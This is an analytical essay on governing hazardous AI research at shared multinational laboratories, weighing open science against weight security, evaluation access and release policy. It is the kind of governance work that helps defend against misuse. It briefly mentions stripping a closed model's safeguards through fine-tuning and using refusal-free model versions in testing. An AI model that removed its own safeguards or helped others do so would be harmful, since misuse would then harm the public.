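# Governing Hazardous AI Research in Open Multinational Facilities

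## Shared public AI laboratories and the work that is dangerous to share

A multinational AI laboratory is a research centre that several governments jointly set up and fund to give scientists access to computers, data and engineers that a single university or small country could not afford. Plans for such laboratories usually include a commitment to open science, which means that staff publish their findings and researchers from many countries may take part.

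Some AI research fits badly with that promise. To find out whether an AI model can help someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus, researchers have to build tests, run them and record the results. Each step produces something that a criminal or a hostile government would want. The laboratory also has to store the model, which is a computer file that can be copied as easily as any other.

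### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

These plans are usually named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954, after scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied for a joint laboratory to help rebuild European science after the war. Its accelerators cost more than any one country would have paid. Chatham House, a London policy institute, traces this history in an essay from around 2024 on whether the model would suit AI, and finds that CERN has already influenced the design of joint organisations in molecular biology and astronomy.

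People who call for a "CERN for AI" want different things, and some want shared computers. In European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, describes the EU's planned gigafactories (very large computing centres for training AI models) as "akin to a CERN for AI". The original plan was for four. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the number had risen to seven, and that ten countries had expressed interest in hosting one. Private companies will bear all the operating costs and are supposed to recover them by selling services, which is quite different from how CERN works.

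Other advocates of a CERN-style body want an institute for safety research. Chatham House names the computer scientist Gary Marcus among them, along with Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute. In some versions, the institute would build no AI systems of its own. It would study the models of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it would need structured access, in which approved people use a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. The companies had made voluntary commitments along these lines, but Chatham House doubted that these would mean much without regulation to back them.

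The most ambitious version is a laboratory that builds leading models itself. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has argued for one in several papers. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years and proposes setting it up as a joint undertaking, a form of partnership under EU law.

The security problem depends heavily on which of these plans is chosen. A computing centre mostly houses other people's models. A safety institute borrows models that may be dangerous, whose owners will want assurances before lending them. A laboratory that trains its own models creates the hazardous model on site, possibly before anyone there knows it is hazardous.

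### The European Future AI Initiative

The plan that has come closest to existing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founding countries. The European Commission is a partner. EFAI is to be an open, non-profit research laboratory, with work "based on open science", meant for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university departments. The founders also hope it will keep talented researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

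It is to start with more than €1 billion in funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the chips on which most AI training runs, and 100 million hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 of them running continuously.

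EFAI does not yet have its legal form. Its founders want a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a joint body with its own legal personality that EU member states can set up for shared digital projects. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. A 2026 overview from the Council of the EU lists several existing EDICs, including one for language technologies, but a frontier AI laboratory would be an unusual use of the form. EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

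As of early December 2026, EFAI has no known public plan for guarding its models, vetting its researchers or handling tests of dangerous capabilities. It would be unfair to make too much of this in the week of its launch, before its legal body has been approved, but some choices that matter for security are already taking shape. For example, if EFAI trains its models on public computers in several countries, its most valuable files may sit on machines that it does not own and that other scientists also use.

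The nearest thing to a public discussion concerns what looks like EFAI's forerunner. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* comments on a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a well-funded non-profit AI laboratory, then due to launch in early 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported in February that the laboratory's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. Its early research priorities included agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the plan was to encourage spin-out companies. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), a July entry in a database of national policies, still listed it as a Commission initiative. EFAI is probably this project under a new name, though that is an inference from their shared non-profit form and largely shared backers.

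CFG thought the initiative should take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work that requires careful institutional oversight", and warned that its research would attract espionage and theft. If EFAI is the successor to that plan, at least some of the people who pushed for it expected it to do sensitive work, and it now also comes with a promise of open science.

The problem may turn out smaller than this suggests. CFG, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, expected that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year. Even with the free computing time, EFAI may be well behind the leading companies, and a laboratory with weaker models has less to guard. I would not base a security policy on that, however, and the same caution applies to any funder.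 A modest laboratory can still test a stronger model that it has borrowed, or discover a training method that a richer organisation then applies on a larger scale.

### Weights, evaluations and dual-use research

Three terms need explaining before the conflict with open science becomes precise.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output comes close to what its makers want. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without permission. They can also alter it, for instance by training it a little further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Open weights* are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The developer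 can later take down the web page but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. In a harmless example, testers set up a practice server with no internet connection and put a made-up code word in a file that only the administrator can open. They deliberately leave one flaw, such as an old backup file in which the administrator's password is still readable. Then they give the model an ordinary user's account and ask it to find the code word. If the model finds the backup, logs in as administrator and prints the code word, it passes. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so the testers repeat the exercise, perhaps twenty times, and count the successes.

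The record of that test is harmless because the flaw exists only on the practice server. Serious evaluations use the kinds of flaws found in working systems, or questions about real laboratory procedures, so the record of a successful run starts to resemble a set of instructions. To learn what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals, testers may also use a version that does not refuse, which is more dangerous than the public version.

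*Dual-use research* is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Taken loosely, this definition covers almost everything. A program that finds software flaws is useful both to engineers who want to repair them and to thieves who want to break in, and so is a good textbook on networks. The term helps in running a laboratory only when it is limited to results that could do serious harm fairly directly, and people disagree about which results those are. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to count under any of these narrower definitions, because attackers can learn what works from the same findings that help defenders decide what to worry about.

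### Four kinds of openness

"Open science" is several promises at once, and a laboratory can keep some without keeping the others.

Open participation is meant to bring in good researchers from any country and give a chance to those whose own countries lack the computers. Chatham House saw this as one of the attractions of a CERN-like body, and CFG points to CERN itself, where the researchers have more than a hundred nationalities. The hazard is in what participants learn and what they can access. A visitor may learn a sensitive method and innocently take it home. Another may have a login that a foreign intelligence service would want to use, and family in a country where that service can apply pressure.

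When researchers make their methods and findings public, other scientists can check the work and build on it, and taxpayers can see what they paid for. Open publication also matters in safety research because if one group discovers that a common safeguard fails, everyone who relies on it needs to know. But in some papers the useful part is also the dangerous part. A detailed account of how a model guided a beginner through a difficult step in growing a pathogen could do harm even if no one outside the laboratory ever had access to the model.

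Researchers who release data, code and weights go further and share the materials themselves. Others can then rerun an experiment exactly, which a written description seldom allows, and small companies and universities have something to build on. But a mistaken release of weights cannot be undone. Publishing test questions creates a different problem, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Testers therefore have a reason to keep even harmless questions private.

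Open governance concerns who makes decisions and whether outsiders can see how they are made. At CERN, each member state has one vote on the council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Chatham House thought this arrangement helps protect CERN from capture by any single interest. That argument has some force for EFAI, which seven governments share with companies contributing €800 million. Of the four norms, open governance increases the danger least. A laboratory can publish its rules, its budget and the number of applications it rejected without revealing anything about a model. Risk assessments and security plans are harder to handle, because council members may need to read them to make decisions, and each copy sent to another capital must also be protected.

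In practice, an institution can follow some of these norms without following the others. Several AI companies publish weights for anyone to download while keeping their offices, hiring and decisions closed. A public laboratory could do the opposite, welcoming visitors and publishing its council's minutes while withholding the weights. It is therefore more useful to ask which of these promises EFAI means to keep, and for which projects, than to ask whether it will be "open", which is too vague to settle much.

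### What there is to protect

A shared public AI laboratory has three kinds of hazardous material: model weights, test materials and results, and know-how. They leak in different ways, so a safeguard that works for one may do little for another.

Weights are the most like ordinary valuables because they exist as files in known places. A laboratory can encrypt them, limit which machines may read them and watch for large transfers. RAND, an American research institute, grades such protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A theft cannot be undone, and the thief gets the benefit of all the training without paying for it. Protection is harder because researchers need to use the model, a problem that structured access only partly solves. Chatham House mentions a concern among researchers that designing good evaluations may require being able to copy a model, which could let it spread before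 anyone has tested it adequately. Work on how models function internally may be easier to accommodate, since it does not always need the latest models.

Test materials and results, including questions, answer keys, practice environments and logs of what the model did, are smaller and harder to keep track of. A few pages, short enough to email, may be enough to do harm. But the laboratory cannot just lock them away, because a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If a test finds a real flaw in widely used software, its maintainers need to know, preferably before anyone else does.

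Know-how is the hardest to contain. Much of it consists of algorithmic insights, which are methods for improving AI systems that people can carry in their heads, such as which training recipe works or which promising idea failed after six months of work. Securing the servers doesn't stop researchers from sharing these insights in conversation. A laboratory can choose whom it tells and can put obligations into contracts, but researchers change jobs, and for the most part the institution wants them to spread what they know. EFAI's founders are counting on this, since they hope the laboratory's work will lead to new companies.

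### Where the positions divide

Some people want an open facility that excludes hazardous work, much as CERN's founding convention excludes work for military purposes. Others want a facility with an open tier, where normal scientific openness applies, and a restricted tier, where people, projects and outputs need specific approval. CFG leans towards this option, asking for "openness and transparency where responsible, and security where necessary". Others would put the hazardous work in a closed joint laboratory with vetted staff. Still others would have governments inspect AI development instead of sharing a laboratory.

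Part of the disagreement is about whether hazardous work can be separated from the rest. The training that makes a model a better programmer may also make it better at breaking into computers, so a laboratory that avoids work on cyberattacks could still end up with a model that is good at them. People also disagree about whether a boundary inside a shared building would hold when visitors come and go and colleagues on both sides know each other well. Those who doubt it tend to favour closure, but closure has its own drawbacks, especially for a laboratory that relies on outside critics and foreign recruits to do good work. Someone must also decide which projects are too dangerous to share, and seven governments may not agree on that or on how far to trust the country where the model weights are kept.

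## The case for an open facility that leaves hazardous work out

The simplest way to reconcile open science with dangerous research is to put them in different institutions. On this view, a shared laboratory publishes everything it produces, admits researchers from many countries and turns down any project whose results it could not publish. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon asks its own national institute, which can vet staff under national law and answers only to that government.

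Few people defend both parts of this position. Physicists have argued for keeping hazardous work out and AI researchers have argued for openness, so the full case has to combine their arguments. Its supporters have a working example in CERN.

### The two clauses in CERN's convention

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, because the duty to publish makes the laboratory of little use to a defence ministry, and the exclusion of military work leaves it with few reasons to keep secrets.

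CERN's founders expected governments to keep their own secrets, and to keep them out of the shared laboratory. Article III commits member states to exchanging people and technical information, but lets any of them withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. Article VI forbids CERN's directors and staff to take instructions from any government.

The physicist John Ellis describes how CERN keeps military work out in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues. About 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries carry out most of CERN's projects. Non-member countries sign agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes, and the memoranda for individual experiments contain similar wording. CERN also turns partners away. Ellis recalls visiting a research group abroad with a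 CERN director-general. The meeting ended early because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. Another institute lost its chance to work with CERN when checks showed that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some partner institutes do both civilian and military research, separated by a fence across the campus, and CERN works only with the civilian groups. Ellis admits that it is difficult to check whether every visiting scientist respects the rule.

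Ellis thinks avoiding military ties "played a key role" in making CERN a global centre. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Iran and the United States, and until recently from Russia and Ukraine. In the same volume, Alexander Glazov makes a similar case for DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg whose directors began discussing in 2024 whether to allow military research. Glazov expects such research to restrict access, attract cyberattacks and put off foreign funders, and would rather it were done in dedicated facilities elsewhere.

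This testimony comes from people who know these laboratories well and want them to stay as they are. It is plausible, since a government will more readily let its physicists work beside a rival's if nothing in the building helps the rival's army. But particle physics was an easy subject to share. The convention confines CERN to research on high-energy particles and closely related work, little of which has an obvious military use. A laboratory for general-purpose AI could not adopt a similar limit.

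The clause did not keep politics out either. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. A shared AI laboratory should expect similar ruptures. The open model has an advantage here, because when a country leaves a laboratory that publishes everything, its scientists take home little that they could not have downloaded.

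### What CAIRNE wants to copy

The best-developed European proposal for a faithful copy of CERN comes from CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. Its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, accuse the European Commission of "playing with words" when it describes its gigafactories as akin to a CERN for AI. They credit CERN's success to six attributes:

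1. An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the Commission controls it directly.
3. Each member country appoints a scientific delegate and a political one to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term, so projects can run for decades.
5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
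6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions.

Neither the duty to publish nor the exclusion of military work is on the list, and Hoos and Irgens do not discuss hazardous research. A laboratory could have all six attributes and still run a secure wing. CAIRNE's proposal is therefore compatible with leaving hazardous work out, but it gives no particular reason to do so. The last two attributes also have opposite effects on security. A single site is easier to guard than several, while a steady flow of scientists returning home spreads know-how on purpose. (EFAI, with its private partners and no treaty, would not meet CAIRNE's standard in any case.)

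### Openness as a safety measure

Supporters of open AI research also argue that it is safer. LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open AI, made an early version of this argument in *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It asked for a publicly funded, open-source facility with at least 100,000 AI chips. It argued that academics and enthusiasts will find a model's risks sooner if anyone can examine the model and the data behind it. It also warned that slowing public research would leave companies and states to make advances "in the dark".

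Giving more researchers a model's weights does help find flaws, because they can look for hidden behaviour, retrain the model and check its developer's claims. Fixing those flaws is harder than in open-source software, where maintainers issue a patch and users have every reason to install it. If an open model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the advice will keep the old one. They may even learn from the discovery which model to download. The think tank CFG warns in *Beyond the binary* that well-meant openness can undermine safety where nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

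LAION, one of the most committed advocates of an open public laboratory, expected it to do hazardous work. LAION's petition asked for safety laboratories tied to the open facility, with security levels like those of biological laboratories, and for public access to their results. In a letter to the European Parliament the same year, LAION wanted the highest-risk systems tested in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with robust security controls.

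A second safety argument is that if only a few companies may hold the best models, everyone else depends on their goodwill and on the governments that regulate them. The EU, for example, had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). In June 2026, Marchandon's Reuters story *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* reported growing concern over US export controls on Anthropic's models. A model whose weights are already on European computers is much harder for a foreign government or company to switch off.

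#### Does restriction push people to worse places?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also argues that if governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, people who need AI will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services, or suppliers beyond the reach of Western rules, where supervision is weaker. The pressure to do so is greatest in poorer countries. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, so for many other countries a downloaded model is the only kind they can run and adapt themselves.

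The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, which shows that buyers will evade hardware controls. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using banned public AI tools. This is evidence about employees getting round an employer's ban, perhaps often for convenience. Neither finding concerns people who were refused a dangerous model and found an equally capable one elsewhere.

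Whether withholding a model's weights helps depends on what else is available. If comparable weights are already on the internet, withholding another set achieves little. If the model can do something harmful that no open model can do, people who are refused access have no equivalent to turn to, so withholding it delays them. The delay may be short, since CFG describes open models catching up with closed ones within a few months, but it may be long enough for software companies to repair flaws that the model can find.

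Gomes also points out that attackers can strip the safeguards from closed models. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, with ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. This is a good reason not to treat a closed model as safe. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training examples, close the account or withdraw the service, and it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine.

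Gomes wants weights to be widely distributed, with safeguards built into the chips that run them. Such chips could keep a signed record of large training runs or block unauthorised copies of the most capable models. Gomes concedes that these mechanisms are not yet available on most hardware and that older chips would stay in use for years without them. Until then, another of the paper's scenarios is more useful to a shared laboratory. In it, governments restrict the weights but offer subsidised access through monitored cloud services, which Gomes expects would keep more of the activity where someone can audit it. A shared public laboratory could provide this access. The paper therefore makes a good case for building one, though its case for letting the laboratory publish every model it trains is weaker.

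### EUROPA, an open model with public backing

Europe is already trying the open approach. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, opened a competition to train a European frontier model. The prize was up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The Italian supercomputing centre CINECA listed the conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The model needed at least 400 billion parameters, or weights, a private company had to lead the project, and the winner had to follow open-science principles, including open weights. CINECA listed no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

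The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn that includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Its model should have about 500 billion parameters, cover all 24 official EU languages and come out in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. EUROPA is an example of public funders requiring openness before anyone knows what the model can do, although it is a company-led project using public computers and so not a shared laboratory in the full sense.

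Neither the European Commission nor Domyn mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities when announcing the award (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026; Domyn, 2026). Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has since accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, 2026). Domyn may still be planning such tests, and EUROPA has to comply with the EU's AI Act, which could require them.

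Whether it does may depend on how many of EUROPA's parameters are active during training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and developers of such models must evaluate them for serious dangers even if the weights are open. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Domyn trained a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, on 13 trillion tokens. If EUROPA were trained on the same amount of text with all 500 billion parameters active, training would take about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

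The competition, however, called for modular designs such as a "mixture of experts", where only part of the model processes each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active at a time, the total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. This figure is illustrative because Domyn may use far more text. The Commission can also designate a model as risky on other grounds. Still, a design choice that engineers make to save computing time could determine whether the law presumes that EUROPA needs testing.

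Some companies that publish weights have become more selective. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). EUROPA's funders asked for both the strongest model the consortium could build and its weights.

### Dangerous abilities that nobody sought

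CERN can apply its military rule because military work is usually visible in advance. It can check whether a partner institute builds missiles before signing an agreement. But a dangerous ability in an AI model may become visible only after training, so a rule against hazardous projects does not cover a project with a harmless purpose that produces a hazardous result. For instance, a model that becomes skilled at programming may also become skilled at breaking into computers.

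Biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly done a poor job of forecasting what AI will be able to do. "We're constantly surprised," Pannu said (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). If that is right, a laboratory that plans to publish its model weights has to test them for dangerous capabilities first, but serious testing of this kind is the kind of work the laboratory promised to leave out.

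Developers can try to avoid the problem by removing hazardous material from the training data. Some leading developers voluntarily exclude data on viruses, for example. This may help in biology, where some of the most dangerous knowledge is in identifiable datasets, although Pannu notes that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky. Filtering is much less promising for cyberattacks, because a developer cannot remove everything useful to a hacker and still have a good programming model. The laboratory would also still need to check whether the filtering had worked.

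### Passing the test to a national institute

Instead of running the test itself, the laboratory could send each finished model to a national institute and publish the weights once the institute approves them. This would solve part of the problem, because the questions, practice targets and records of successful attacks would stay with people who have clearance to see them, and visiting researchers would never have access to them.

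The model itself would remain a problem. From the later stages of training until the institute gives its answer, the open laboratory would hold weights that may be dangerous, in a building or on a network designed for visitors. The weights could be stolen during that time, so the laboratory would have to protect them as if they were known to be dangerous.

If the institute then advises against publication, the laboratory could delete the model and lose months of public computing time, or hand the model over to the institute and lose control of its own work. If it keeps the model, it will have a restricted tier that it didn't plan for. Repairing the model would also be difficult, because the engineers need to know what went wrong, and a useful explanation would bring some of the hazardous information back into the laboratory. They would also have to decide whether to publish the training method.

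Letting one country's institute block publication also creates a political problem, because it gives that country a veto over a laboratory that others helped to pay for. CERN's founders tried to prevent this kind of influence when they barred staff from taking instructions from governments. The institute might cite security and refuse to give its reasons, and scientists from the other countries would have to take its word. Several institutes could share the job, but then several would need access to the model, and it is unclear whether they could test it well enough.

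Handing over the test therefore moves the most sensitive materials to a better place, but leaves the laboratory with a custody problem and a decision it no longer fully controls. How much this matters depends on the laboratory's ambitions. A laboratory that studies models that are already public, or trains models clearly weaker than those anyone can download, could publish nearly everything after a fairly light check. It would still need to watch for specialised models, which can be weak in general but unusually strong in one dangerous field. Leaving hazardous work out is a reasonable policy for such a laboratory, and probably the cheapest. The policy suits EUROPA less well, because the competition asked for a model that could outperform the best in the world.

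## The case for one facility with open and restricted tiers

A laboratory that does its own hazardous work does not need to hand its models to a national institute, but it has to keep that work separate from everything its visitors can see. CFG has published the most detailed plan for this, in a 2024 report and a 2025 blueprint. The proposed laboratory would publish most of its research and do a smaller part of its work behind a security boundary.

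In a single facility with open and restricted tiers, the people who build a model could also help test and repair it. Some of the engineers would have clearance to read the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, and safety researchers would have ready access to the strongest models. However, someone would have to decide what belongs in each tier and revisit those decisions as the models change.

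### How a project would enter the laboratory

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, divides the work into lower and upper security tiers, which correspond to an open and a restricted tier. The open tier would hold most of the research and be protected at SL1 to SL2 on RAND's security scale, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The restricted tier would be protected at SL3 to SL4. SL3 should hold off criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 should hold off most standard operations by the leading state hacking services.

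The restricted tier would hold models that exceeded the laboratory's own risk thresholds, along with some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering. It would also house a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure), which would evaluate models, collect reports of AI threats from companies and pass its findings to national authorities. Juijn and colleagues want RAID to be independent of regulators so that companies are not afraid to report incidents. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could stay in the open tier along with many practical applications.

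In the 2025 blueprint, CFG borrows its procedure for assigning projects to tiers from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which questions its programme directors hard at the start and then gives them a great deal of freedom. A prospective director would spend three months refining a plan that covers strategy, resources, measures of success and checkpoints, and defending it before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. If the plan is approved, the leadership would place the programme in a tier, and it would run for five to seven years with outside reviews at the agreed checkpoints.

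The laboratory also has to decide where each programme's staff will work. In a distributed programme, the director coordinates universities and companies across Europe. An in-house team works at a central site, often in secure rooms and with its own security liaison. Restricted programmes would almost always be in-house and open ones usually distributed, although training a large model might need an in-house team even if nothing about it were secret.

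Some proposals would be easy to place. A study of how small public models represent grammar could be open and distributed. A tool that finds flaws in power grid software would go to a restricted in-house team, because an attacker could use it as easily as a grid operator. A project to make a general-purpose model better at programming is much harder to place, and a laboratory of this kind would probably have many such projects.

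Distributed programmes also make it politically easier to choose a host country. Sensitive work needs a well-guarded central site, which only one country can have, but the others can still receive research money and computing centres.

### Full and partial members

There would also be two classes of membership for countries. Full members would have votes and access to restricted models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. CFG would begin with countries from the EU and the European Economic Area, along with the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

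The laboratory would not decide every case by nationality alone. It could turn away a company from a full-member country if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government, and it could admit a university from a non-member country to a particular programme under strict rules. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access or its membership.

Juijn and colleagues would also require any government that wants access to restricted research to meet strict cybersecurity requirements. In practice, this could create a further class of member, because a full member with poorly protected ministries might vote on the laboratory's strategy without being able to read the documents behind it.

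### Three ways to release a model

CFG would begin by publishing weights openly, so that small companies could build on models they could not afford to train. If a model were too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license its weights to qualified firms, which would help pay for the laboratory's programmes and sell services based on the model. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and answer customers' requests through a hosted service.

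The licensing stage looks like the weak point. Every licensee holds a complete copy of the model, so five licensees give a thief five more places to steal it from, and the laboratory's own security is no longer enough to protect it. A contract can only punish a careless firm afterwards. In *Beyond the binary*, CFG doubts that licence terms are effective, citing allegations that Meta's open models were put to Chinese military use despite an explicit prohibition. Private licences with a few named firms would be easier to enforce than a notice on a public download. Even so, CFG prefers licensing to hosting where possible because it wants the laboratory to concentrate on research, which means accepting less control over fairly dangerous models.

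### What a researcher can do without a copy

A hosted service is one form of structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file and a tool, so a developer can keep the file and let people use the tool. This requires controls on who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification so that users cannot remove the restrictions on use.

Withholding part of a release is a poor substitute for restricted access. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without limits.

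How much research an interface allows depends on what the laboratory builds into it. Suppose a model scores badly on a hacking test, and an outside researcher wants to know whether the model lacks the skill or is failing to show it.

An ordinary interface gives the researcher only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the replies. This can reveal a dangerous ability, but a failure is hard to interpret. The laboratory can help by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or by showing the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as black-box access, because the researcher can't see the model's internal workings. However, a dishonest evaluator could use the version that doesn't refuse requests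 to plan a real attack.

Deeper access comes in degrees. With grey-box access, the researcher sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access also lets the researcher see the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Our researcher could now train the model on a few practice break-ins. If its score jumped, the model probably had most of the skill already. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) treats fine-tuning as necessary for finding everything a model can do.

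These methods make testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they also reveal more to someone who means harm. Fine-tuning can show an evaluator how to get round a model's safeguards, and word probabilities can be enough to work out part of the model's design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

A laboratory can offer much of this without giving anyone the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a shared research service that already does so for open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to the service, which runs it on a large model and returns the results. The service cannot run closed models such as Claude because their owners do not release the weights. A multinational laboratory would own its restricted models, so it could build a similar service for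 them.

A copy of the weights still has the advantage that a researcher can try any experiment and repeat it years later on exactly the same model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the provider of a hosted model may change the version without notice or add filters that distort the results. These problems matter most when the researcher is checking the provider's own claims. But the provider loses control over users once they download the weights, and many researchers could not run a copy anyway. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that the chips needed to run one of Meta's large open models would cost at least $200,000.

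For most outside research, deep access through a hosted service therefore seems better than letting researchers download the model. There is little evidence on how safe it is. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, found that the debate rested largely on theory, and warned that users may be able to use their access to one part of a model to extract information about another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different kinds of access on theft as an unanswered question. Charnock and colleagues, however, think developers can probably manage the risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor does and supervised reading rooms.

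The length of access can matter as much as its depth. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fine-tuning experiment is hard to design, run and check in a week.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

The blueprint starts from openness and adds restrictions as the risks grow. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, dated July 2025 and posted on a research archive in February 2026, puts more of the burden on the developer. It proposes that openness be "granted in proportion to demonstrated safety", so a developer would need credible evidence of safety before releasing a powerful model.

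One way to present that evidence is a safety case, a method the UK's institute has been developing. A developer makes a precise claim, gives the evidence for it and explains why the evidence supports it. The claim might be that beginners with access to the model get no further in planning an attack than beginners with a search engine. The evidence might be a trial comparing the two groups, and the developer would have to argue that the trial was realistic enough to trust.

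CFG expects that most models could remain open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, it suggests letting only verified researchers download the weights, an idea it takes from controlled biomedical databases. Others could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. CFG also accepts that some future models may not be safe to open at any level, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

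National AI safety institutes would take the lead in setting the thresholds. This would make it harder for the laboratory to choose convenient ones, but the institutes don't yet have a common standard to apply. An example CFG gives from 2025 shows how far apart two developers' release decisions can be when each makes its own rules. Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its updated R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous.

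The proposal also depends on good access for testers. If they have only a few days and an ordinary interface, a model may look safe because they had no chance to find the problem.

### When the danger appears halfway

In a hypothetical open programme, universities in four countries train a model to write more reliable software. In the third year, one team notices that the model has become very good at finding flaws in other people's code. By then each university has copies of the weights, dozens of students have used them, and two papers on the training method are nearly finished.

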